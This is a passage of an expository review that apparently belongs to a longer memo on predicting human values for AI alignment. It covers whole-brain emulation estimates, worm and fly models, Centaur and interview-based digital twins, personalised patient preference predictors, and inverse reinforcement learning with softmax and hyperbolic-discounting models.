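How much computing an emulation needs depends on where the scale separation lies. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish eleven levels of detail, from high-level modules of the kind used in early AI down to quantum interactions. In an informal poll at their workshop, most experts thought an emulation would need levels 4 to 6. Two hoped for something simpler, and two thought levels 8 or 9 might be necessary at first. The table gives Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for a human brain running in real time. The dates are when a million dollars would buy enough hardware. The earlier date is based on the price trend for supercomputers, and the later one on the trend for ordinary computers.

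| Level | What the model keeps track of | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking network | When each neuron fires and the state of each synapse | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019–2042 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Also currents, voltages and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033–2068 |
| 6. Metabolome | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 1,000,000 | 10²⁵ | 2044–2087 |
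| 10. Single molecules | The position and velocity of every molecule | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2111–2201 |

These figures are only orders of magnitude. The inputs for level 4 (10¹⁵ connections, ten operations each, a thousand times a second) actually multiply to 10¹⁹, but a tenfold error hardly matters when the next level down needs thousands of times more computing.

The memo starts from a scenario in the 2025 report that needs 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, and reduces this to between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ by updating synapses only when something happens at them and using less precise arithmetic. These figures are close to Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for level 4, although the scenario includes the currents and voltages that belong to level 5. They are this low mostly because the scenario divides each neuron into five compartments, while Sandberg and Bostrom's level 5 allows about ten thousand.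 Nobody yet knows how many compartments a faithful model needs, so the lower estimate is hopeful rather than established.

Storing and moving data is now a bigger obstacle than calculation speed. The memo estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips to hold the state of its synapses in memory, and the chips would spend much of their time waiting for data. Researchers at Fudan University ran into this problem in 2024 when they simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. The model ran at 1/120th of natural speed. It wasn't an emulation of a human brain, because the researchers guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's head and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

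The memo forecasts that by the end of 2027 the world's AI chips could run about 5,000 emulations if they did nothing else. So even if scanning were free, a programme could consult only a small sample of people, and letting each of them deliberate for years would take far more computing.

### A body and surroundings

An emulated brain needs signals from a body and a world for the body to act in. Sandberg and Bostrom think these are comparatively easy to simulate. They estimate that a body would take about 10¹⁴ operations a second and convincing surroundings a few times that, much less than the brain itself would need. A much cruder environment, perhaps borrowed from a video game, would be enough for early experiments, though they think a human would find it confining. Newly started emulations might also have to learn to use their unfamiliar bodies.

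They suggest that simple models of nutrients and hormones would be enough to produce a realistic response to hunger. That may be true of eating, but bodily states affect many other preferences, even in insects. Zanichelli and colleagues report that hungry fruit flies often choose cooler places and well-fed ones choose warmer places. Flies kept alone can become more aggressive, and females lose interest in males for a while after mating. A modeller who wanted to know what temperature a fly prefers would first have to decide whether the simulated fly had eaten.

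The builders of a human emulation would face the same decision. A brain that receives no signals of tiredness or pain might judge like the transplant surgeon after a good night's sleep, which is what someone correcting his judgement would want. But if it also never felt hungry or afraid, it might come to think that hunger and fear don't matter much. Leaving the body out would also be a choice of bodily state, and probably one that no living person has been in.

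### The worm

People who doubt that emulation is possible often point to *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons. Researchers published its wiring diagram in 1986, but nobody has yet produced a convincing emulation of it.

Part of the reason is that the diagram was incomplete. It was a composite of several animals, and later work found that as many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. It contained no measurements of how the neurons behave, so researchers have had to borrow many of the missing values from other species. It also omitted signals that bypass synapses. Randi and colleagues activated neurons with light and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took different routes from those the anatomy predicted.

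The worm is also hard to record. Its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second as it crawls, and its body twists into shapes that tracking software cannot follow. The best recordings cover half of its neurons when it is immobilised and less than a third when it moves freely. Schons cites these difficulties in reply to sceptics, arguing that the worm is not simply an easier version of a larger animal, because each species presents its own difficulties. This is a fair point about recording, but it is less reassuring about neuropeptides, which larger brains also have and a human emulation would have to deal with.

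Models have improved nonetheless. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, can make a simulated body crawl, but in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass from the neurons to the body and not back. In BAAIWorm (2024), signals pass in both directions. It models 136 neurons in fine detail and connects them to a body with 96 muscles in a simulated environment, where the worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real one does. Its builders checked five neurons against direct electrical measurements and adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings. The model can't learn, includes fewer than half of the worm's neurons and was designed to reproduce only this kind of movement, so its success is weak evidence that it would do anything else correctly.

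### The fly and the mouse

Work on the fruit fly is more encouraging. In 2024 a large collaboration published the wiring diagram of an adult female brain, with about 140,000 neurons and over 50 million synapses, after an estimated 33 person-years of proofreading. Shiu and colleagues turned it into a working model with very few additions. They modeled every neuron as the same simple unit, which adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. They used software predictions of each neuron's chemical signal to decide whether it excites or inhibits others, and counted synapses to set the relative strength of each connection. They fitted only one number, the strength per synapse, which was the same for the entire brain. To set it, they activated the neurons that taste sugar and adjusted the number until a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts responded at about 80% of its maximum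 rate.

They then tested the model against real flies, mostly on feeding and on cleaning the antennae. They compared its activity with recordings and silenced or activated particular neurons in both the model and the animals. Of 164 predictions, 91% were correct. They also learned from the model that one group of taste neurons inhibits feeding, which was not known before. This is good evidence that wiring alone can determine a lot of behaviour, at least in circuits that biologists already understood well enough to test. But the simulated neurons are silent unless something stimulates them, there are no hormones, and the model doesn't learn. It can reproduce how a fly extends its mouthparts when it tastes sugar, but not how its appetite changes after a meal.

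Virtual flies can walk and fly realistically without an emulated brain. NeuroMechFly has an anatomically accurate body with 65 segments, and a similar model by Vaxenburg and colleagues makes rapid turns in the air. The controllers that move their limbs are either much simpler than a fly's brain or artificial neural networks trained to copy real movements. A later version of NeuroMechFly includes a model of part of the visual system, based on the fly's actual wiring, which it uses to follow another fly. This is progress towards putting an emulated brain in a body, but lifelike movement is not evidence that anyone has done so. In 2026 Schons still considered Shiu's model far from a complete virtual fly, and the memo's author agrees that emulating the whole animal is out of reach.

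Claims about emulated mice are easier to judge, because nobody has a wiring diagram of a whole mouse brain. The MICrONS consortium has mapped a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, with some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Before removing the tissue, the researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the animal's neurons during fourteen 80-minute sessions over six days. This combination is the most valuable part of the project, because researchers can compare a neuron's structure with its activity. Proofreaders have completed only a small fraction of the volume. Recordings from the visual cortex are also less useful for learning what the mouse wanted than for learning what it saw.

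### Learning the model from recordings

Researchers may be able to avoid most of this biology by training a machine-learning system to reproduce a brain's activity. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli et al., 2024), a review of ways neuroscience might make AI safer, calls such systems "digital twins". A sensory twin predicts how part of the brain responds to sights or sounds. An embodied twin would control a virtual body and learn from both brain activity and behaviour, predicting each moment from the ones before.

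Mineault and colleagues think that biophysically detailed simulation is probably many years away and would be very inefficient. They also warn against ignoring biology altogether, because nobody can say in advance which properties of the brain make people safe to deal with. An embodied twin is a compromise between the two approaches. They have doubts about copying people in any case, because a faithful copy of a human brain would include its prejudices and capacity for violence, and they don't think that using someone like Gandhi as the template would resolve those doubts. They would rather copy selected abilities, such as cooperation. For predicting a person's values, however, a copy without their prejudices would be less accurate, and anyone who wanted to remove the prejudices would do better to do so openly at a later step.

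Early digital twins of small animals show how much data the approach needs. Simeon and colleagues pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained several kinds of neural network to predict the worms' neural activity. The predictions were accurate for up to about 20 seconds. Each doubling of the data cut the error by a factor of about 1.6, so the researchers estimated they would need about 8,400 worms to predict about two minutes of activity. Nobody could collect a comparable amount of data from one person, and pooling data from many people would blur the individual differences that value prediction is meant to capture.

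Experiments that interfere with the brain provide better evidence about causes. Cowley and colleagues filmed 459 pairs of courting flies and, in different groups of males, silenced one of 23 types of visual neuron. They trained a network to predict each male's movements and song from what he could see. When training on data from flies with a silenced type, they switched off the corresponding unit in the network, which forced each unit to take on the role of its biological counterpart. They used no neural recordings in training, but the network's activity had a correlation of 35% with recordings from real flies, which is modest but better than one might expect from behaviour alone. An ordinary twin trained only on observations can't separate causes from coincidences. It might predict a person's reactions very well in familiar situations but fail in the unfamiliar ones for which people want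 value prediction.

A twin has one clear advantage over an emulation, because the person stays alive and can say whether the twin is right. But researchers can't currently record enough single neurons in a healthy human to train one.

### Whether emulation could come before very capable AI

In 2008 it was reasonable to think that emulation might arrive before AI. Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out that emulation had a well-defined goal and seemed achievable by extending existing technology, whereas nobody could measure how far AI was from success. They concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is detailed enough. That forecast was mostly about computers, which are no longer the field's main constraint.

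Schons now estimates that an accurate model of a brain with fewer than a million neurons is three to eight years away. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher and the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts a human simulation a few decades away, but one of the institute's scientists worked on the 2025 report, so this is hardly an independent estimate.

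Schons also expects the first emulations to represent a generic human. They would combine measurements from many individuals, as the first worm diagram did, because no single brain will supply enough data. He considers transferring a particular person's memories and personality a further and more speculative step. A composite human might help show what people have in common, but it would have no history of its own, and it is unclear whose values it would predict.

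The memo predicts that AI will match people across the board within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, so emulation would come too late to help with that transition. Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. The memo says that spending on the scale of the AI industry's would bring emulation forward considerably, but that such spending is unlikely to come in time. Schons took up the subject because he hoped that transferring human thought and behaviour into AI would make it share our values, but he has become less confident of this as AI progress has sped up.

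Very capable AI might then finish the job quickly by taking over the proofreading, designing better experiments and finding more efficient ways to run the models. Schons doubts this would save much time, because the work involves dozens of interdependent steps, and many of them can't go faster than the underlying chemistry. Tissue takes weeks to prepare, and neurons in a dish take months to mature. The memo, which assumes a superintelligent AI, describes similar obstacles but gives a much shorter timetable. Researchers would have to work out how neurons behave and test the whole process on mice before scanning a human. The memo's most optimistic estimate is six months, assuming everything works the first time and about $10 billion of equipment is available, but more than a year seems more likely. Testing an emulation for value prediction would take longer, unless it ran much faster than real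 time, because watching it for a week wouldn't show whether its values will drift over ten years.

The memo sets aside the long-term use of emulations as a "ground-truth" for human values. A delay would do less harm to that use, since humanity could postpone its largest decisions until the emulations were ready. But the AI that helped build them would already have to be safe, without having learned its values from them, so it would need a more limited goal. People would also have to trust it to scan and reconstruct the brains accurately, because a small change to the brains' learning rules could alter what the simulated people came to want.

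## Training a model to imitate people

A human brain emulation is probably decades away, but researchers can now train models to imitate people. They start with a language model, which predicts the next word of a text. When the text is an interview, the next word is something a person said, so the model can already predict what people say to some extent.

Researchers improve on this in two ways. They can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on records of what people said or chose, and this changes the numbers inside it. Or they can condition it, which means leaving those numbers alone and writing a prompt that describes one person, perhaps with an interview transcript or a completed questionnaire, and instructs the model to answer as that person would. Fine-tuning needs a lot of data, so researchers mostly use it to teach a model how people in general behave. Conditioning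 can work with the amount of data one person can provide in an afternoon.

### Centaur

The best-known attempt at fine-tuning is *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025). The researchers first assembled Psych-101, a data set of 160 psychological experiments in which 60,092 participants made 10,681,650 choices. The experiments cover memory, learning, planning and decisions under uncertainty. Many are "bandit" tasks, in which people choose repeatedly between options that pay out like slot machines. The researchers rewrote every session as ordinary text, including the instructions, what the participant saw and what they chose.

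They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on these transcripts. They froze the model's existing parameters and trained additional ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. Only errors on the participants' responses counted in training, so the model learned to predict choices rather than the wording of instructions. One pass through the data took about five days on a single graphics processor.

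For the main test, the researchers held back 10% of the participants in each experiment. Before each choice, Centaur received the transcript up to that point and assigned a probability to every possible response. If it assigned probability p to the person's choice, its score was −log p, so lower scores were better. Centaur's average score was 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.44), or 64%. The table converts the other scores in the same way. The cognitive models were established theories, each designed for one kind of task.

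| What the models had to predict | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar task with a new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A bandit task with a third option | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning problems | 19% | 15% | Not tested |

Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one of the familiar experiments. It also worked when the researchers replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets. The cognitive model for the three-option task scored little better than the 33% expected from guessing. Psych-101 includes bandit tasks with more than three options, so this task was less new to Centaur than it sounds. Centaur also did well on several kinds of experiment that were missing from its training data, including moral decisions and economic games.

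The comparison is a little unfair to the cognitive models. Psychologists usually fit such a model to some of a person's choices and use it to predict the rest, but here the models were tested on people whose choices had not been used to fit them.

### Predicting the next choice and acting alone

A model can predict each of a person's choices well without behaving like a person. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a game with two slot machines, one of which pays out more often until their payout rates swap without warning. Most people change machines a few turns later. A model that expects everyone to repeat their last choice is right on almost every turn, missing only the change. But if it plays the game itself, it will tend to stay with the first machine forever.

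The researchers had Centaur play the game by feeding its own choices back into the prompt. Centaur had predicted choices in this game better than Llama had, but when playing, it adapted to the swap less well than Llama did, and in some runs it never adapted. The choices it had predicted came from a simple learning formula, not from people, so the other two tasks are more informative.

Centaur was trained on the horizon task, in which participants choose between two machines, knowing whether they have one choice left or six. People with six choices explore more, because they can use what they learn in later choices. Centaur did not reproduce this effect and, unlike people's, its choices did not improve over time. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test was new to Centaur. Participants have to discover an unstated rule for sorting cards, such as by colour, and notice when it changes. Centaur was much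 more likely than people to persist with an old rule or abandon a correct one.

Binz and colleagues had run such tests themselves, and they consider them much stronger than tests of ordinary prediction. In their version of the horizon task, Centaur earned about as much as people did and explored in a similar way. The two teams measured somewhat different statistics, but they can't both be right about whether Centaur explores as people do.

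The disagreement matters more for simulating Fred through a year of studying ethics than for predicting his answer to one new question. To predict one answer, a system can use Fred's actual record, much as Centaur uses a person's earlier choices to predict the next one. In the year-long simulation, the model has to predict each new opinion from a record that includes the opinions it has already predicted.

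Liu and Ding (2026) argue in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* that Centaur has a fundamental weakness in understanding instructions. According to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, they think it learned statistical shortcuts from its training data and does not base its answers on what the questions mean. If so, Centaur could predict wrongly when an instruction changes, even if the rest of the task looks familiar. This would be a serious fault in a simulated patient. If someone asks whether Fred would accept an operation, then changes one word so that recovery is unlikely, Fred's answer should depend on that word.

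Other critics doubt that Centaur models thinking at all. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition and suggests that it would fit almost any data with enough statistical regularity. Binz and colleagues have some evidence that it wouldn't. In a set of economic games, Centaur predicted human responses with 64% accuracy, but the responses of an artificial agent with matching statistics with only 35% accuracy. So what it learned is fairly specific to people. But this doesn't show that it makes choices the way people do, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether matching behaviour is evidence of matching mechanisms.

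Centaur's creators present it as a step towards a theory of the mind. *AI that thinks like us*, an announcement from their institute, Helmholtz Munich, says they next want to find out which computations inside Centaur correspond to particular ways of making decisions. Other researchers are already using it in place of human participants. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) claims that people often struggle to tell Centaur's data from human data, and proposes adding traits to the prompt, for example to have it simulate a 30-year-old with strong obsessive-compulsive tendencies.

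In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents designed experiments, Centaur supplied 25 artificial participants for each, and the agents developed theories to explain the results. The researchers then tested the theories in ten experiments with real people and concluded that theories built this way can carry over to humans. This counts in Centaur's favour, at least for the repeated two-option choices used in these experiments.

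### Agents built from interviews

Centaur represents people in general. To predict one person's values, researchers need information about that person, and the obvious way to get it is to ask them.

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It asked for their life stories and views on social issues, and made up follow-up questions as it went. The participants then completed the General Social Survey (a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances), a personality test, five economic games for real money and five published experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. To simulate a participant, the researchers put that person's interview transcript into a language model's prompt and told the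 model to answer as that person.

The first version of the study became famous for its 85% figure, which is the agents' accuracy on the survey divided by the participants' consistency with their own earlier answers. A later revision repeats the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model. The table gives the percentage of survey answers each method got right, not adjusted for participants' consistency.

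| Basis of the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Simulations given only a person's age, sex, race and politics were hardly better than simulations given nothing about the person. With both the interview and the survey answers, the simulations closed two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer and the rate at which participants repeated their own answers. The researchers also fine-tuned a smaller open model on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the same questions, which raised accuracy to 75.2%.

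Some of this success is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview, but the transcripts still contained the answers to about 10% of the remaining questions and gave a basis for inferring another 40%. For instance, a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work, but that inference is about the person's circumstances, not their values. The simulations also needed surprisingly little material, since accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when the researchers deleted a random 80% of each interview.

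The economic games are a better test of what people care about when it costs them money. Participants made choices such as how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations with interviews and survey answers were wrong by 0.29 on average. Simulations with only demographic details were wrong by 0.27, and predicting the average choice for everyone was wrong by 0.28. The participants' own choices differed by 0.21 between the two sessions. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal the values people express but not how those values affect their behaviour when money or reputation is at stake.

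Three of the researchers founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, and a fourth owns shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed. They have published their code and offer other academics the survey responses, but have not released the interviews.

### Digital twins of two thousand people

Other researchers have found that such simulations are much worse at predicting individuals. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, used a public data set of about 2,000 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They created a "digital twin" of each person by putting all of that person's answers into GPT-4.1's prompt. They then invited the real people to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects such as privacy, politics and hiring algorithms,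 and gave the twins the same questions.

Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For twins given only 14 demographic facts, it was 0.15. A second measure, accuracy, was how close each answer came to the person's, as a proportion of the answer scale. Full twins were 74.8% accurate, demographic twins 74.6%, a model given no information about the person 73.4%, and random answers 62.9%.

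Twins can rank people more accurately without their answers being any closer to those people's actual answers. Suppose two similar people rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might both answer 3, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. The full twins correctly show which person feels less in control, but all four answers are wrong by one point.

Newer models did not solve the problem. Peng and colleagues tried several models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the participants' data, but the best correlation from any set-up was only 0.23. Twins based on Centaur did worse than those based on GPT, perhaps because the underlying Llama model was weaker or the new studies were too different from Psych-101.

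The errors were also systematic. In 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than the people's. The twins' answers showed more trust, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare and more acceptance of hiring algorithms, and they were correct on factual questions that the people being imitated got wrong. The twins were less accurate for people who were poorer, less educated or further from the political centre.

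A bias shared by the twins is a problem even when predicting the values of a population, because averaging across many twins cancels out only random errors. The twins' average answer differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, which the researchers say makes it roughly as informative as asking ten people.

### Why the results differ

Part of the gap comes from how the researchers calculated their correlations. Park and colleagues originally calculated them across all the questions for one person, whereas Peng and colleagues calculated them across all the people for one question. Almost everyone approves of kindness and disapproves of theft, so an agent that predicts those answers will do well on the first measure, even if it predicts the same answers for every person.

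The choice of questions probably matters more than the use of interviews, since survey answers worked just as well as interviews in Park and colleagues' study. The General Social Survey asks about attitudes and circumstances, which people also describe in interviews and other survey answers. Peng and colleagues deliberately used new studies, many of them experiments with unfamiliar material. When Park and colleagues moved from attitudes to economic games, their simulations also failed to improve on demographics.

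A better base model may account for some of the difference. Peng and colleagues found that full twins were closer to a generic model than to the people they represented. Park and colleagues tested for the same problem using Claude Opus 5.5. Their best simulations agreed with the person they represented 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time. But they used survey questions, so their result doesn't show that the newer model would do better on Peng's experiments.

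Twins also seem to work better when the new question closely resembles the old ones. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) gave language models the characteristics and past ratings of 301 young smokers and asked how effective the smokers would find other messages. The twins' ratings varied more than other models' ratings, which the researchers take as a sign that the twins had learned individual preferences. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) recommends stating whether a twin should match a population or an individual, because it can pass one test and fail another. A hospital trying to predict one patient's choice could not rely on a twin that only matched the public.

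### Speaking for a patient who cannot speak

Hospitals already rely on this kind of prediction. When a patient can't make decisions, relatives often have to say what the patient would have chosen. They are frequently wrong, and many find the responsibility very distressing.

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor, which would use surveys to estimate what people similar to the patient usually want. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* applies this to a young woman in a coma. Surveys might show that most young women of her background would not want continued tube feeding, and the predictor would then predict that she wouldn't either. Critics objected that even an accurate prediction would fail to respect her autonomy, because it would not be based on her own reasons.

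*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) defends a personalised patient preference predictor, or P4. It would be a language model fine-tuned on text by or about the patient, such as emails, blog posts, health records, questionnaires and interviews. Ideally the patient would choose in advance which of these to include. The P4 would predict what the patient would have chosen when they were last able to make their own decisions. Relatives and doctors would normally consider its prediction alongside other evidence and remain responsible for the decision. For patients whom no one knows well, it might be the only guide to what they wanted.

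Earp and colleagues have not yet completed and tested a prototype. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the most similar model, which used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants. It was up to 70.6% accurate, which its developers consider at least as good as typical estimates of relatives' accuracy. But it didn't learn from patients' emails or conversations, so its results are weak evidence that training on them would help.

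Earp and colleagues rely on Park's 85% as evidence about language models, and say that a P4 with that accuracy would be much better than most relatives. This seems to compare two different measures, because the 85% is relative to how consistently people answer a survey, while relatives' scores are normally plain agreement. Plain agreement for Park's best simulations without fine-tuning is 72.8%, even with a newer model. None of the survey questions was about turning off a ventilator.

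Starke and Jox, critics who later helped build the Swiss prototype, worry that a P4 might repeat the most common opinions in its original training data even when the patient held the opposite view. Earp and colleagues reply that this is a technical problem, and that only experiments can show how serious it is. Peng's results suggest it is quite serious, though most of those twins used prompts rather than fine-tuning. A bias towards common answers would most harm patients with unusual wishes, who are also the ones who most need a personal predictor.

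It is also hard to check whether a P4 is right, because the patient can't confirm its prediction. Researchers would have to test it on healthy people's answers to hypothetical cases, or on patients who answered shortly before they lost the ability to decide. Earp and colleagues point out that relatives' judgements have the same problem.

Another objection is that respecting a patient requires understanding their reasons, which a language model cannot do. Earp and colleagues think it is still useful to know that Grandpa refuses treatment in certain conditions, even if nobody knows why. They add that a P4 could offer reasons for people to assess, such as a 1990 email in which John wrote that he never wanted to be kept alive if he couldn't communicate. A real email like this would be very valuable, but a language model can also invent a plausible reason, so someone would have to find the email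 before relying on it.

The ethicist Annoni goes further and disputes the usual link between judging on a patient's behalf and respecting their autonomy. Earp and co-authors (2025) replied to this critique. In the 2026 paper, Earp and colleagues accept that autonomy isn't the only consideration but think a patient's former preferences deserve at least some weight. That claim is hard to deny, and it is enough to justify trying to predict those preferences.

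Critics also say that social media posts show people as they want others to see them. Earp and colleagues answer that people do the same in formal conversations about their care, where they may exaggerate their devotion to family or religion. Other critics fear that relatives will find it hard to disagree with a machine that produces a number. Earp and colleagues would make the system optional and start with small trials to check for this kind of pressure.

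One critic argues that a P4 is needlessly indirect, since patients could write down their wishes in an advance directive. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of campaigns have persuaded few people to write one, and cite a review that found no evidence that planning ahead makes people's care match their goals. The most promising suggestion is for a P4 to draft the directive while the patient is well, and for the patient to correct and approve it. The corrections would also show how often the predictions were wrong.

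Earp and colleagues think a P4's prediction should sometimes differ from what the patient would actually choose. If someone had refused injections because of a morbid fear of needles, they think the prediction should be based on the person's deeper values instead of the fear. But a model that had learned to imitate this person would predict another refusal, just as an imitator of Fred would ask for box A.

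### Whether prediction needs a model of the mind

General-purpose language models predict people well without an explicit account of beliefs, desires and mistakes, which the needle case suggests value prediction requires. Before any fine-tuning, Llama predicted participants in Psych-101 almost as well as cognitive models that specialists had designed for the purpose. In Park's study, Claude Opus 5.5 with interviews and survey answers did as well as a conventional machine-learning system that had learned from other participants' answers to the same questions (72.8% against 72.6%). Its simulations also predicted well which of five experimental treatments would have large effects, with a correlation of 0.92, though they typically made the effects about five times too big.

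Defenders of pure prediction can point to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold. Even Namazova and colleagues accept that a simulated participant could be useful without explaining anything. An explicit theory also doesn't guarantee that a model will work in new situations, as the cognitive model's score on the three-option bandit task shows. And a language model may have to learn something like a theory of beliefs and desires to predict people so well, in which case building another by hand would be a waste of effort.

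Nobody can check a prediction of Fred's idealised values the way biologists can check AlphaFold's predictions against measured protein shapes, so people need some other reason to trust the process that produced it. Successful imitation is weak evidence, because a model can be right about familiar cases for reasons that don't apply to new ones. Peng and colleagues found an example when they tested for the tendency to accept whichever option is already selected. The twins showed this effect strongly in a famous experiment but not in a new one the researchers designed, probably because they had learned the published result rather than the human tendency behind it.

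The twins were more knowledgeable and rational than the people they copied, which could help in predicting idealised values. But nobody chose these improvements, and they came with more trust in strangers and more enthusiasm for technology. When a twin's answer differs from the person's, the twin may have corrected a mistake or replaced the person's opinion with one from the base model.

An imitator is probably enough to predict what people would say today about familiar subjects, and building a detailed cognitive model first would be a poor use of time. A theory of how people reach their opinions would be most useful for predicting idealised values, where there are no real answers to imitate.

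The two approaches can also help each other. Binz and colleagues used Centaur to improve an explicit theory of how people choose between products with several ratings. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the theory did not, then revised the theory to account for them. The revised theory was almost as accurate as Centaur but simple enough for people to read.

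## Inferring values from choices when people make mistakes

Researchers can also use a theory of decision-making to infer a person's values from their choices. Machine learning researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a machine to behave in ways that score highly on a given reward function. The inverse method searches for a reward function that explains the person's behaviour, which serves as an estimate of their utility function.

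*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) gives two reasons to infer rewards from a person's behavior. One is to copy the behavior, as when an engineer wants a robot to drive like an expert. The inferred rewards then don't have to match what the driver wanted, as long as the robot drives well. The other is to predict the driver's values, which requires the rewards to be right.

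Inferring a person's values from their choices requires a decision rule, which describes how values and beliefs lead to choices. The simplest rule is that people always choose the best option available. Nobody is that reliable, so researchers more often assume that people are more likely to choose a better option than a worse one.

### The softmax rule

The standard version of that assumption is the softmax rule. For a choice between two options, A and B, it gives the probability of choosing A as

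P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−b(uA − uB)))

Here uA and uB are the utilities of the two options, and b measures how reliably the person picks the better one. If b is 0, the person picks each option half the time. As b increases, they choose the better option more often, even when it is only slightly better.

Suppose someone offered tea or coffee picks tea 80% of the time. The odds are four to one, so rearranging the formula gives uA − uB = ln(4)/b, or about 1.39/b. This difference depends on b, which nobody has observed.

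| Assumed b | Utility of tea minus utility of coffee | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | The person prefers tea but is fairly careless |
| 2 | 0.69 | The person prefers tea by less and is more careful |
| −1 | −1.39 | The person prefers coffee and usually picks the wrong drink |

All three explanations fit the choices equally well. Another thousand choices would make the 80% estimate more precise but wouldn't help decide between the explanations, because the data determine only the product of b and the utility difference.

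Confusing the first two explanations is often harmless, since an AI that doubled all of someone's utilities would still rank every outcome in the same order. It matters more if the person's reliability varies. If their reliability b is 2 when they are rested and 0.5 when they are tired, choosing one option over another 80% of the time implies a utility difference of 0.69 when rested and 2.77 when tired. An AI that used the same b for both would underestimate how much the choices they make when tired matter to them.

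If the AI confused either of the first two with the third, it would give the person coffee for the rest of their life, which would be a disaster. An AI that left out Fred's mistaken belief about the diamond would need roughly a negative b to explain his requests for box A, even though a negative b sounds absurd.

### Ignorance and temptation

Using a single number for reliability assumes that mistakes are random, but many human mistakes go the same way every time. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) added two systematic mistakes to the softmax rule. The first is acting on false beliefs. The simulated people choose based on what they believe about the world, and they update those beliefs when they see something new.

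The second is hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to overvalue whatever is available immediately. A reward that is d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures the person's impatience. If k is 1, $100 today is worth 100, while $110 tomorrow is worth 110/2 = 55, so the person takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth 100/31 = 3.23, and $110 in 31 days is worth 110/32 = 3.44, so they would rather wait for the larger sum. On day 30, they change their mind and take the $100.

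People differ in whether they foresee that their preferences will change. A "naive" planner expects to keep their present preferences, while a "sophisticated" planner knows they will give in to temptation. Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small map that has a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest route to the cafe. It passes a donut store, and when she gets close she turns off and eats there. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route to the cafe to avoid the donut store.

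The program infers someone's preferences from their route by comparing many possible people, each with a different combination of utilities, beliefs, impatience, noise and type of planner. It calculates how likely each would be to take the observed route, then uses Bayes' rule to turn this into a probability for each combination. From Alice's route, it infers that she either acts very randomly or is naive. If she is naive, she must prefer the cafe to the donut store, because she set off towards the cafe, but not strongly enough to resist the donut store.

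Some routes have more possible explanations than others. If the noodle shop is closed, Beth may have taken the long way round because she wanted noodles and didn't know it was closed. The program assigns some probability to each explanation.

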